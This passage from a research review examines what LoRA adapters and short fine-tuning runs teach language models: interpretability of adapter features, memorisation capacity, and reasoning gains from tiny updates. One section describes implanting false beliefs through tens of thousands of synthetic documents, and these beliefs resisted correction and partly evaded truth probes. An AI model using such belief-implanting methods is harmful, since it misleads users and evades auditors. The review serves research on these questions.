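The improvement supports their analysis, although the adjustments were made together and any of them might have helped. It is less certain what the new directions mean. Suppose a base model represents whether a sentence mentions money and, separately, whether it mentions water. A tuned model could combine the two into one new direction that separates the senses of "bank". This direction would help with the task, but the base model would already have had all the information in it. The poor transfer also fits a combination of clues that works in one kind of text, since a model that had learned something general about the senses should have transferred better.

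*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026), a single-author preprint by an independent researcher, makes a more sweeping claim. Prasanth K trained adapters of rank 4 to 32 on Gemma-2-9B with 10,000 instruction examples, then subtracted the base model's activations from the tuned model's to isolate what the adapter changed. A published dictionary for the base model reconstructed these differences with a relative error between 1.13 and 2.46, which is worse than always guessing zero (an error of 1). New dictionaries trained on the differences had errors between 0.34 and 0.65. He concludes that adapters use features that tools built for the base model may not detect, which would matter to anyone auditing a tuned model for safety.

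A simpler explanation for the old dictionary's failure is that it learned to rebuild whole activations, not differences between them. Suppose the base model's activation is 3A + B and the tuned model's is A + 4B, where A and B are both old features. The difference is −2A + 3B, and the dictionary can't rebuild the −2A because this kind of autoencoder can't give a feature a negative amount. It also adds a constant vector suited to whole activations, which could swamp a small difference. The error was largest at layer 5, where the differences were smallest. Feature drift alone could therefore produce much of this result.

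The geometric evidence is inconclusive too. On average, a new feature's closest match in the old dictionary had a cosine of 0.071. Prasanth K compares this with an expected value of about 0 for random directions, but that value is for a single pair. The best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would also have a cosine of about 0.07. So the new features match the old ones no better than chance, which could mean that they really are new or that training barely moved many of them from their random starting points. He acknowledges that he did not compare two dictionaries trained separately on the same base model, which might also match poorly.

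The most serious limitation, as he says, is that the tuned models gave the same outputs as the base model on his test prompts. There was therefore no new behaviour to explain, and he could not test whether the new features do anything. The preprint is a useful warning about dictionaries, but it is not evidence that LoRA taught Gemma a skill.

### What a base model's dictionary can miss

The warning also applies to studies that find only old features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) tunes a small Gemma model on four tasks and reads it throughout with fixed dictionaries, on the reasoning that any change in the readings must then come from the model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the same design and defines a feature's drift as its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start. It also checks which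 tokens activate the feature, to separate formatting such as line breaks from the content of a problem.

This design can show that an old feature became more or less active, but the dictionary has no entry for a feature that didn't exist when it was made. The autoencoder either leaves a new feature out or represents it as a mixture of old ones, which would look like drift. The refusal direction might be an example, since 64 old features reproduced enough of it to control the behaviour but missed most of its length.

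The old dictionary's average error can also fail to reveal a new feature. Suppose tuning adds a feature that is active on one token in a thousand. Even if the old dictionary failed completely on those tokens, the unexplained share of the variance would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice beside the shifts that Galichin and colleagues measured. A skill that matters only in rare situations could easily depend on such a feature.

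Training one dictionary on the base and tuned models at once avoids part of the problem, because the dictionary can include features that only the tuned model uses. Galichin and colleagues cite work of this kind that found features for using tools and for apologising in instruction-tuned models. But a base model's training data contains many apologies, so the model can presumably write one before tuning. A feature that appears only after tuning may therefore affect when the model apologises without giving it the ability to do so.

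## How many new facts an adapter can hold

Researchers can measure how much new information an adapter can hold by training it on invented facts, such as random phone numbers for fictional people. If the tuned model gives the numbers correctly, it must have learned them during tuning, whereas a feature that appears after tuning may be a rearrangement of old ones.

### Counting stored bits

With the arithmetic coding that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used for prompts, a string x to which the model gives probability p(x) takes about −log₂ p(x) bits. Suppose someone draws 64 tokens at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a model that has never seen the string needs at least 704 bits on average. If a tuned model needs only 300, its training must have stored the other 404. In general,

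stored(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

The strings have to be random. If a tuned model encodes an English sentence in fewer bits, it may have memorised the sentence, or it may just have become better at English.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng trained adapters on up to thousands of random strings at a time and defined an adapter's capacity as the largest total number of bits it could store. They measured less than a quarter of a bit per string for strings left out of training, so the method does not count storage that isn't there. The table gives results for a transformer with 2.2 million parameters, small enough to train each update for 256,000 steps.

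| Update | Trained numbers | Bits stored per trained number |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2,215,488 | 3.95 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 16 | 196,608 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 3 | 36,864 | 2.99 |
| LoRA, all matrices, rank 1 | 12,288 | 2.39 |
| LoRA, feed-forward matrices only, rank 5 | 38,400 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, attention matrices only, rank 8 | 36,864 | 2.03 |
| Soft prompt, 190 vectors | 36,480 | 0.19 |

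These figures are lower bounds, because most were still rising by a few per cent with each doubling of training time. They are close to the 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines assumed.

How much an adapter can store depends on its position as well as its size. At nearly the same size, an adapter on the feed-forward matrices stored 50% more than one on the attention matrices. On Qwen2.5-0.5B it stored more than four times as much (2.27 bits against 0.53), though the attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate. One likely reason is that a feed-forward adapter directly changes the vector from which the model predicts the next token, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions. The soft prompt stored about a sixteenth as much as the rank-3 adapter, which has the same number of trained parameters.

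In this table, the bits per trained number rise with rank. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* that efficiency peaks at a low rank and then declines. They measured the longest list of invented names and phone numbers an adapter could hold before its accuracy fell below a set level, using ranks from 2 to 1,024 on models with 8 billion parameters. Both results could be right if efficiency rises over the first few ranks and then falls.

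### Storage without pretraining

Tan and colleagues also put a rank-16 adapter on a network with random weights. The first version of their paper, *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, reported that without a structured base model "the capacity all but disappears", which would mean that an adapter needs pretrained features even to memorise noise. The current version attributes the effect to the random network's output layer, which was too weak to give any token a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter did.

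Tan and colleagues then added one trained number that multiplies all the output scores, and the capacity rose from 0.71 to 3.23 bits per trained number. With the same addition, the adapter stored slightly less on the pretrained network, 2.96 bits. Pretraining therefore does not increase an adapter's capacity for random strings. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a very different result when they tried to train a random network on school arithmetic. An adapter can learn arbitrary facts by itself, but it relies on the base model for almost everything a skill requires.

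### From stored bits to exact recall

Saving bits on a text is not the same as being able to recite it. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, studied the difference on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained adapters of many ranks to reproduce passages and phone lists of many lengths, and measured the drop in average loss, ΔL. They call the formula that fits their results the Parametric Memory Law:

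ΔL = C · r^α · n^(−β) + b

Here r is the rank, n is the number of tokens to memorise, and C, α, β and b are constants fitted for each model and kind of text. If α were 0.5, an adapter would need four times the rank to double the first term. The formula explains more than 98% of the variation in ΔL, even when the passages range from ordinary prose to random tokens.

The fit leaves out every run whose average loss fell to 0.69 or below, so the law describes text that an adapter has only partly learned. The cutoff is ln 2, the loss on a token to which the model gives a probability of one half. A model that always picks its most probable token gets every token with a probability above one half right, because no other token can be more probable. It can also get a less probable token right, such as one with a probability of 0.4 when the next most probable has 0.3.

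A model can have a low average loss and still predict one token badly. Suppose it gives 99 tokens of a 100-token passage a probability of 0.99 and the remaining token a probability of 0.1. The average loss is only 0.03, but the model will probably get that token wrong and then continue from text that contains the error. Xu and colleagues found many runs in which both the loss and the accuracy were almost zero. In one set of runs, a single position in the text accounted for 28% of the first errors.

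An adapter can memorize more text if it is trained only on tokens that the model still gives a probability below one half. On random text of up to 10,000 tokens, this method raised the average accuracy of a rank-128 adapter on Qwen3-8B from 40% to 100%. The adapter was the same size in both cases, so ordinary training had not used its full capacity. An adapter that can't recite its training data may therefore still have room for more.

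### Three thousand facts in a small adapter

Research long suggested that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach models facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by how reliably a model could already answer them. They found that models learn unknown facts slowly through supervised fine-tuning, which mainly teaches them to use their existing knowledge better. Learning these facts also made the models hallucinate more.

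Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used a similar classification to test how many new facts a very small adapter could hold. They wrote 21,036 questions from a database of facts and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each one with ten different prompts. The model never answered 14,373 of them correctly, and these counted as unknown. They then trained rank-1 adapters for the feed-forward matrices on between 1 and 3,000 of the unknown facts, making ten passes through the data.

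Adapters trained on 500 new facts recalled all of them, and those trained on 3,000 recalled 98%. When the researchers mixed in ten facts the model already knew for every new one, recall of the 3,000 fell to 48%. They attributed the drop to slower learning, not to a limit on what the adapter could learn.

A rough calculation supports them. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with three feed-forward matrices each, and every one of these matrices connects a width of 4,096 to a width of 14,336. A rank-1 adapter on all of them has

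32 × 3 × (4,096 + 14,336) ≈ 1.77 million trained numbers

At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter can hold about 3.5 million bits. A random eight-digit number contains about 26 bits, so 50 bits is a generous allowance for a short answer such as the name of a town. Three thousand such answers would take 150,000 bits, about 4% of the capacity. Facts the model already knows should add almost nothing.

By the same arithmetic, a rank-16 adapter on all the matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 1.6 million facts. This estimate is rough, because Tan and colleagues measured nothing larger than 1.5 billion parameters, and their runs were far longer than most fine-tuning.

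### What the new facts displace

In Pletenev and colleagues' experiment, training an adapter on new facts damaged the model long before the adapter was near full. After training on ten new facts, the model always gave wrong answers to 409 of the 2,732 questions it had previously always got right, and it gave fewer than half as many different answers across the whole test. In runs of this size, it answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times.

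Ten facts take up perhaps 500 bits, so the adapter can't have displaced old knowledge for lack of space. More likely, a tiny, unbalanced training set taught the model to favour a few answers. The learning rate, 0.001, was also a hundred times what Biderman and colleagues used to train adapters on code, and a lower rate might have done less harm. The collapse into a few answers was much milder with 50 or more facts, but the model still lost hundreds of facts it had known.

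Before training, the model declined to answer 15% of the time, with replies such as "I couldn't find any information". After ten updates on a single new fact, it declined about a quarter as often, and after most of the larger runs it almost never did. The tuning data contained only questions with confident answers, and a handful of these were enough to make the model decline far less often. This may partly explain why Gekhman and colleagues' models made up more answers.

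A model may also already hold a fact labeled "unknown." In one run, Pletenev and colleagues trained on one unknown fact and ten known ones, and 45 facts went from never right to always right. At least 44 of those can't have come from the training set. In about nine cases the model had previously declined to answer, so tuning brought out a fact it already held. An experiment that trains on facts a model merely fails to state will therefore measure some elicitation along with teaching. Training on random strings or invented phone numbers avoids this problem.

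### Rewards and secrets

Whether an adapter learns a fact also depends on the kind of training. Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in two ways, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tried eight answers to each question and earned a reward for each right one. Most of the questions asked for a detail from a record in the prompt, but some asked for secret codes that appeared only in the answers.

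Supervised training stored the codes, but needed repeated copies of them. The adapter stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit code that appeared once in the data and so was trained on three times. It stored 18.9 bits with four copies and 23.8 with sixteen. GRPO did not store any part of any code. The model never guessed an eight-digit code correctly, so it never received a reward for one. Even for two-digit codes with 64 copies in the data, it was right at most ten times in 1,536 attempts at each code.

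Supervised training and reinforcement learning with GRPO reached about the same accuracy on three-digit addition, which the model could mostly do already. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and GRPO stored about 57. Reinforcement learning therefore stores some of its training answers, but only ones the model already produces often, as Li and Liu's formula predicts.

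Tan and colleagues' results on secrets complicate the view that LoRA is safe for private data, which two other studies support. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, had them write freely, and checked the output with plagiarism software. When each paper appeared twenty times in the data, more than half of the fully tuned model's output paraphrased its training text, while LoRA's plagiarism rate stayed near zero. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* reports that LoRA cut memorisation up to tenfold when several parties trained a shared model without pooling their data.

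Wang and Li put adapters only on the attention layers, the placement that stores the least. Their plagiarism test also measures what a model outputs without being asked for it, whereas a secret code comes out when someone asks the right question. An adapter could therefore easily pass the test and still hold every phone number in its training data.

### Reciting a fact and using it

An adapter can memorize examples perfectly without learning the rule that connects them. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 values of the formula 3x + 5y + 7 without stating the formula. A rank-16 adapter got 100% of the pairs of x and y it had seen right, but only 41% of new pairs. Training on the tokens to which the model still gave a probability below one half raised accuracy on new pairs to 54%.

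The form of the training data makes a large difference to how well an adapter learns facts. Back and colleagues trained adapters on the contents of 15 recent research papers and had a language model grade answers to 450 questions about them. Llama-3.1-8B received an average grade of 5.89 when trained on question-and-answer pairs written from the papers, against 3.19 when trained on the original text, although the pairs contained only 50% more tokens. Adding summaries and rewritten versions raised the grade to 6.82. Facts stored in the weights can still be harder to use than facts in the prompt. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment with news events, the tuned model did better when the event was in its prompt.

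In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts implanted in a model behave like the rest of its knowledge. They chose 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, and had a language model turn these into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture. For comparison, they also tried putting the claim in a prompt and editing the weights directly with a method called AlphaEdit.

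One claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F rather than the usual 350 °F. Slocum and colleagues asked the tuned model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Except on the most absurd claims, models with an adapter generally relied on the implanted fact in tasks like these. Models with the claim in the prompt did too, but the directly edited models mostly did not.

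When the researchers told the models that they had learned something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted models mostly went back to true answers, while the adapter-tuned models hardly changed. The tuned models also kept to the implanted claims through four rounds of argument with another model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted claims either.

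A language model wrote all 40,000 documents from a few paragraphs, so they may add little new information. They seem to connect the claim to other things the model knows, such as how ovens wear out. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a key reason the claims carried over to other tasks, and that paraphrases of the description did not work as well. So a model needs a great deal of varied text to learn to use a fact, even though storing it may take only a few dozen bits.

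The evidence is least clear for the strictly new claims, which were about events after the model's training data ended. The true events were surprising, so the untuned model often agreed with the false version. Agreement with that version after tuning is therefore weak evidence of what the adapter taught. The researchers also used another language model to judge the answers and excluded those it rated ambiguous.

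Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes picked out most of the false claims, but they missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. The synthetic documents had quirks of wording that the probes might have detected, so the model does not necessarily reject the claims that the probes picked out.

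The clearest sign of a shallow change came from the claim about gravity. The tuned model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text stating that law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could correctly identify the law as the error. Tuning had changed which law the model applied by default but had not erased what it learned about gravity in pretraining.

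## Reasoning gains from a handful of trained numbers

An adapter with a million trained numbers has plenty of room to store facts. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all of that room by training only 13 numbers. They report that reinforcement learning on those numbers raised the GSM8K score of a Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion weights from 76% to 91%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes.

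### How TinyLoRA works

An ordinary LoRA adapter can't be that small. Even at rank 1, it has about 3 million trained numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. LoRA-XS, the variant that Kirkby and O'Neill tried, still needs at least one number for every matrix it adapts.

TinyLoRA, the method of Morris and colleagues, goes lower. It splits a weight matrix W into rank-1 pieces σuvᵀ and keeps the r strongest. The output directions u become the columns of U, the input directions v become the columns of V, and the strengths σ go on the diagonal of Σ. The update is

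W′ = W + UΣ(c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + cₘPₘ)Vᵀ

Each P is an r by r matrix of random numbers that never changes. Training adjusts only the multipliers c₁ to cₘ.

Suppose r is 2, the two strongest pieces have strengths 6 and 2, and there is one random matrix, with rows (0.5, −1) and (1, 0.2). If training sets c₁ to 0.1, then

W′ = W + 0.3u₁v₁ᵀ − 0.6u₁v₂ᵀ + 0.2u₂v₁ᵀ + 0.04u₂v₂ᵀ

The first and last terms slightly strengthen pieces that W already had. The middle terms connect those pieces, so an input along v₂, which used to produce an output along u₂, now also produces some along −u₁. Training can scale all four terms together but can't change their proportions, and the update stays within W's top two directions. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments because larger values did worse.

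Sharing multipliers across matrices reduces the count further. The 7-billion-parameter model has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so one multiplier per matrix gives 196 trained numbers. With 13 trained numbers, about fifteen matrices share each multiplier. A shared multiplier still changes each matrix differently, because every matrix has its own U, Σ and V.

### School arithmetic, and the starting score

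Training on GSM8K made three passes through 7,500 problems. In reinforcement learning, the model tried each problem four times per pass and earned a reward when its final answer exactly matched the correct one. In supervised tuning, it learned to reproduce the worked answers. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each size and averaged the results over three random seeds.

Reinforcement learning reached 91% with 13 trained numbers and 95% with 120. Supervised tuning reached 83% with 13 and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million.

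The February 2026 text gives two scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before tuning, so the gain from training the 13 numbers is uncertain. The discussion of GSM8K gives 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. A table of harder benchmarks gives 88.2%, which makes the gain 3 points, and lists 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version.

The 88.2% is a different model's score. Morris and colleagues took that row of the table from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where the identical row describes Qwen2.5-7B before any post-training. The 76% is probably a real measurement of the instruction-tuned model. Training a single number reportedly raised the model's score by about five points to nearly 82%, which fits a start of 76% or 77% but not 88%. The 3-billion-parameter model also started lower in the GSM8K experiments than in the table, since one of its runs gained over ten points and ended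 at 70%. Some doubt remains because the paper's model names are inconsistent. It refers in places to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and to Qwen3-8B, and reports 94.7% for the latter with 13 trained numbers.

The 76% starting score, if correct, is strangely low. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a GSM8K score of 85.4% for the 7-billion-parameter base model with four solved examples in its prompt. The instruction-tuned version starts nine points lower, so it is probably failing at something other than arithmetic, such as laying out or ending its answers. Well over half of the 15-point gain could come from a skill the model already had, which a better prompt would also have brought out.

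### Competition problems

For the harder benchmarks, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 difficult problems, with eight attempts at each, and tested on six sets. The table gives the scores on three of these sets and the average across all six, in per cent.

| Model, as labelled | Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 76.0 | 55.0 | 2.1 | 32.7 |
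| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 80.9 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 504 | 86.1 | 66.6 | 16.7 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.1 billion | 87.0 | 69.0 | 15.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |
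| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 0 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 13.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 392 | 86.0 | 74.8 | 26.7 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 7.6 billion | 90.2 | 80.2 | 40.0 | 59.5 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, training 13 numbers gives 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gives 87%. But the first and last rows for that model are Zeng and colleagues' scores for the base model, while the middle rows are labeled as the instruction-tuned model. If the label is right, the comparison exaggerates the gain. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives the instruction-tuned model 75.5% on MATH, the larger set from which MATH500 comes, so training 13 numbers, which brought it to 74.6%, may not have improved it. If Morris and colleagues started from the base model, the label is wrong and the gains are correct.

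This problem doesn't affect the mathematics model if its name is right, because Zeng and colleagues' figures are for a model of the same name. Training 392 numbers in that model recovered 70% of the gain and reached 26.7% on the AIME, against 40.0% with full fine-tuning. The hardest problems seem to need more than a few hundred bytes of trained parameters.

### What a reward can carry

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between the two kinds of training by the information each supplies. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, and less if the result is predictable. If the model is right with probability p, the reward carries

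H(R) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A right-or-wrong reward R provides at most H(R) bits per attempt, which is 1 bit when the probability p of a correct answer is 0.5, about 0.8 bits when p is 0.76 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. For k attempts at a problem, the total is at most k · H(R). The attempts contain far more text than this, but the model generated them itself, and only the rewards distinguish the good ones. Over many attempts, features that go with right answers build up, while random differences cancel out. In supervised tuning, nothing marks which parts of a worked solution matter, so the model has to fit its wording as well as its method. Thinking Machines made a similar argument for why rank-1 adapters are enough in reinforcement learning.

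The GSM8K run involved 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 rewards, which carry at most 90,000 bits. By comparison, 7,500 worked solutions of about 100 tokens each would carry 750,000 bits at Thinking Machines' figure of one bit per token. By this argument, reinforcement learning should need less capacity than supervised tuning. But the argument doesn't explain why 13 numbers were enough, since they hold only 208 bits, a small fraction of what the rewards could carry. The explanation must lie in some other fact about the task or the model.

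The comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the solutions. The supervised model learned from solutions that someone else wrote, while the model trained with reinforcement learning learned from its own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ if supervised tuning uses the model's own outputs. Testing this with the model's own correct answers would show how much of the gap comes from the reward and how much from unfamiliar prose.

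A one-bit reward doesn't rule out learning something new. AlphaZero learned chess from the results of millions of its games, each result carrying less than two bits. The size of the update limits TinyLoRA more, because 208 bits can't hold the procedures of arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and "only the style has to change", perhaps by making the model write longer answers. Their training curves are consistent with this, since runs with more trained numbers tended to produce longer answers and higher rewards.

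A small adapter may also keep a model closer to its original behavior during reinforcement learning. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and found that the tuned model's output probabilities moved further from the original's as the LoRA rank rose. They proved a limit on this movement only for a single-layer network, and they call the work exploratory.

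### What the 26 bytes leave out

Someone who receives the 13 numbers also needs the random matrices and the code that applies the numbers. A short seed can regenerate the matrices, but the code takes more space. In the bit counts of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the shortest script took 2,080 bits, ten times as many as the 13 numbers, and a script for TinyLoRA would also have to decompose 196 matrices. By that measure, the whole program is probably several hundred bytes long, in the same range as the half-kilobyte program for Olmo3-32B.

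Morris and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which had already gone through supervised tuning on more than a million examples, preference training on about 150,000 pairs of answers, and a round of GRPO. As with s1, post-training may have taught some of what the small update elicited.

Qwen's pretraining may also have given it an advantage. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models for the same performance, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Qwen's developers removed any training text that shared a sequence of at least 13 tokens with a test question if the shared part made up at least 60% of the shorter text. This filter should catch copies, but it would miss a problem of the same type with a different story and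 numbers. Zeng and colleagues also note that Qwen2.5's pretraining included a lot of synthetic data.

### Many attempts by the untrained model

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the untrained model should solve the same problems given enough tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this before Li and Liu proposed it as the definition of elicitation. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

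They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a benchmark called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

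Training more than doubled the chance of success on a single attempt, but by step 450 the model could solve fewer of the olympiad problems within 256 attempts than before training. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Programming showed the same pattern, although the models there were already instruction-tuned. The untrained model could already solve nearly all of MATH500, so that benchmark is a poor test for new abilities.

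With so many attempts, a model can guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the easily guessed problems and read the successful solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The base model had solved seven of these, and five of the six they could judge had at least one valid chain of reasoning. On GSM8K, they found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved.

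Their standard of validity may have been lenient. One solution they print as correct, to a problem about what a town's residents own, gives one sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right. The method is sound, which makes this better than a guess, but most people would not call it solving the problem.

The researchers also found that the base model assigned the reinforced model's solutions about the same probability as its own most likely ones, but they checked this on only two problems. The repeated-attempt results are much stronger evidence that, in these runs, training mostly increased how often the model produced solutions the base model could already find.

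Supervised training on another model's reasoning gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts each was given. This is consistent with the information argument, because long solutions can contain methods the student model lacks.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability

Zeng and colleagues, who trained the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested, disagree with them about what the training does. Their main evidence comes from Mistral-Small-24B. On the 2024 AIME and a slightly easier competition, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base version at every number of attempts up to 128. The share of answers in which it checked or revised an earlier step rose from almost none to about half. Qwen2.5-7B already did this at the start of training and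 changed little.

The results for Qwen may not hold for other base models. But 128 attempts are too few to tell whether Mistral never checked its work or did so once in a thousand answers. Such checks are common in written mathematics, so the base model's training data almost certainly included examples.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning might stall. GRPO compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the average r̄ for the same problem:

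Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε)

Here s is the standard deviation of the rewards and ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets a weight of about 1.73 and the failures get −0.58 each, so training favours the successful solution. If all four fail, which is most likely on problems slightly too hard for the model, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

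Their remedy is to find those problems by sampling 256 attempts at each, have a stronger model write solutions to 20 of them, train briefly on these solutions, and then return to GRPO. They did this three times on each of five models. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with plain GRPO. Because the remedy includes training on a stronger model's solutions, the gain supports Yue and colleagues' finding about learning from a stronger model at least as much as it supports reinforcement learning.

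The average for plain GRPO hides large differences between models. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 14 points and lowered a Llama model's by about 15. The Qwen3-8B gain looks like new ability from rewards alone, but the paper's baseline scores are a reason for caution. Cai and colleagues report that the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of MATH500 in one attempt, while Yue and colleagues report 34.5% and Zeng and colleagues 64.6%. Differences in prompts and sampling can apparently change a base model's score by more than reinforcement learning does, so an unsuitable prompt could make an existing skill look new.

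*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) claims most directly that training can add new ability, arguing that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. In Yue and colleagues' table, coverage fell with every extra 150 steps, so longer training isn't sufficient by itself, but their runs were short and they left open whether much more training would reverse the trend. Such claims don't conflict with the TinyLoRA results, because a long run that changes billions of weights could add new methods even if most of the gain from a short run on school and competition problems fits into a few hundred numbers.

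Short runs make only shallow changes to the model but have a large effect on its behaviour. Solutions that Qwen2.5-7B rarely produced became its usual answers after 150 training steps. An evaluator who samples one answer per question would therefore underestimate what the model could do routinely after a small further update.

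## Languages and tasks absent from pretraining

Short reinforcement learning runs mostly made Qwen models repeat solutions they could already find within a few hundred attempts. To test whether an adapter can teach a new skill, researchers need one that the base model can't have learned in pretraining. Human languages are a common choice because the developers of a multilingual model usually publish a list of its training languages. Invented tasks give better control, but most experiments with them use small models.

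### Adapters for new languages

Around 2020, the leading multilingual models covered about 100 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and retraining one to add another language took a lot of compute. In *MAD-X*, Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020) instead trained a set of bottleneck adapters for each language. They used XLM-R Base, a 270-million-parameter model that Facebook had pretrained on 100 languages, and tested the method mainly on finding the names of people, places and organisations in text.

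The method trains separate adapters for the language and the task. A language adapter learns to fill in missing words in plain text, such as Quechua Wikipedia articles. A task adapter learns to find names from labelled sentences in another language, such as English, while the English language adapter is in place. To find names in Quechua, the researchers swap the English language adapter for the Quechua one, so the model needs no labelled Quechua sentences.

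The experiments covered 16 languages, eight of them absent from XLM-R's pretraining data. These eight had small Wikipedias, from 22,000 articles in Quechua down to 4,000 in Guarani. The table gives the average F1 score over all 256 combinations of training and test language. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model misses names or marks words that aren't names.

| Method | Trained numbers | Average F1 |
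|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on labelled sentences | 270 million | 32.6 |
| Full fine-tuning on plain text in the test language, then on labelled sentences | 270 million | 35.2 |
| Task adapter only | 0.88 million | 29.8 |
| Language and task adapters | 7.96 million | 37.6 |
| Language, task and embedding adapters | 8.25 million | 38.2 |

Full fine-tuning on text in the test language helped with 9 of the 16 languages, but the gains seemed to vanish for those with little text. Adapters with 3% as many parameters as the model did better than full fine-tuning when trained on the same kind of text. This may be partly because training a model on labelled sentences in one language can overwrite what it has just learned about another, whereas adapters keep the two separate.

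The task adapter, with 0.88 million trained parameters, did as well as full fine-tuning when the labelled sentences were in English, which the model already knew (44.5 against 44.2). When they were in Guarani, which it didn't know, the task adapter scored 21.9 and full fine-tuning 31.2. Adding the language and embedding adapters raised the Guarani score to 30.4 but required about nine times as many trained parameters in total.

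### New scripts and new vocabulary

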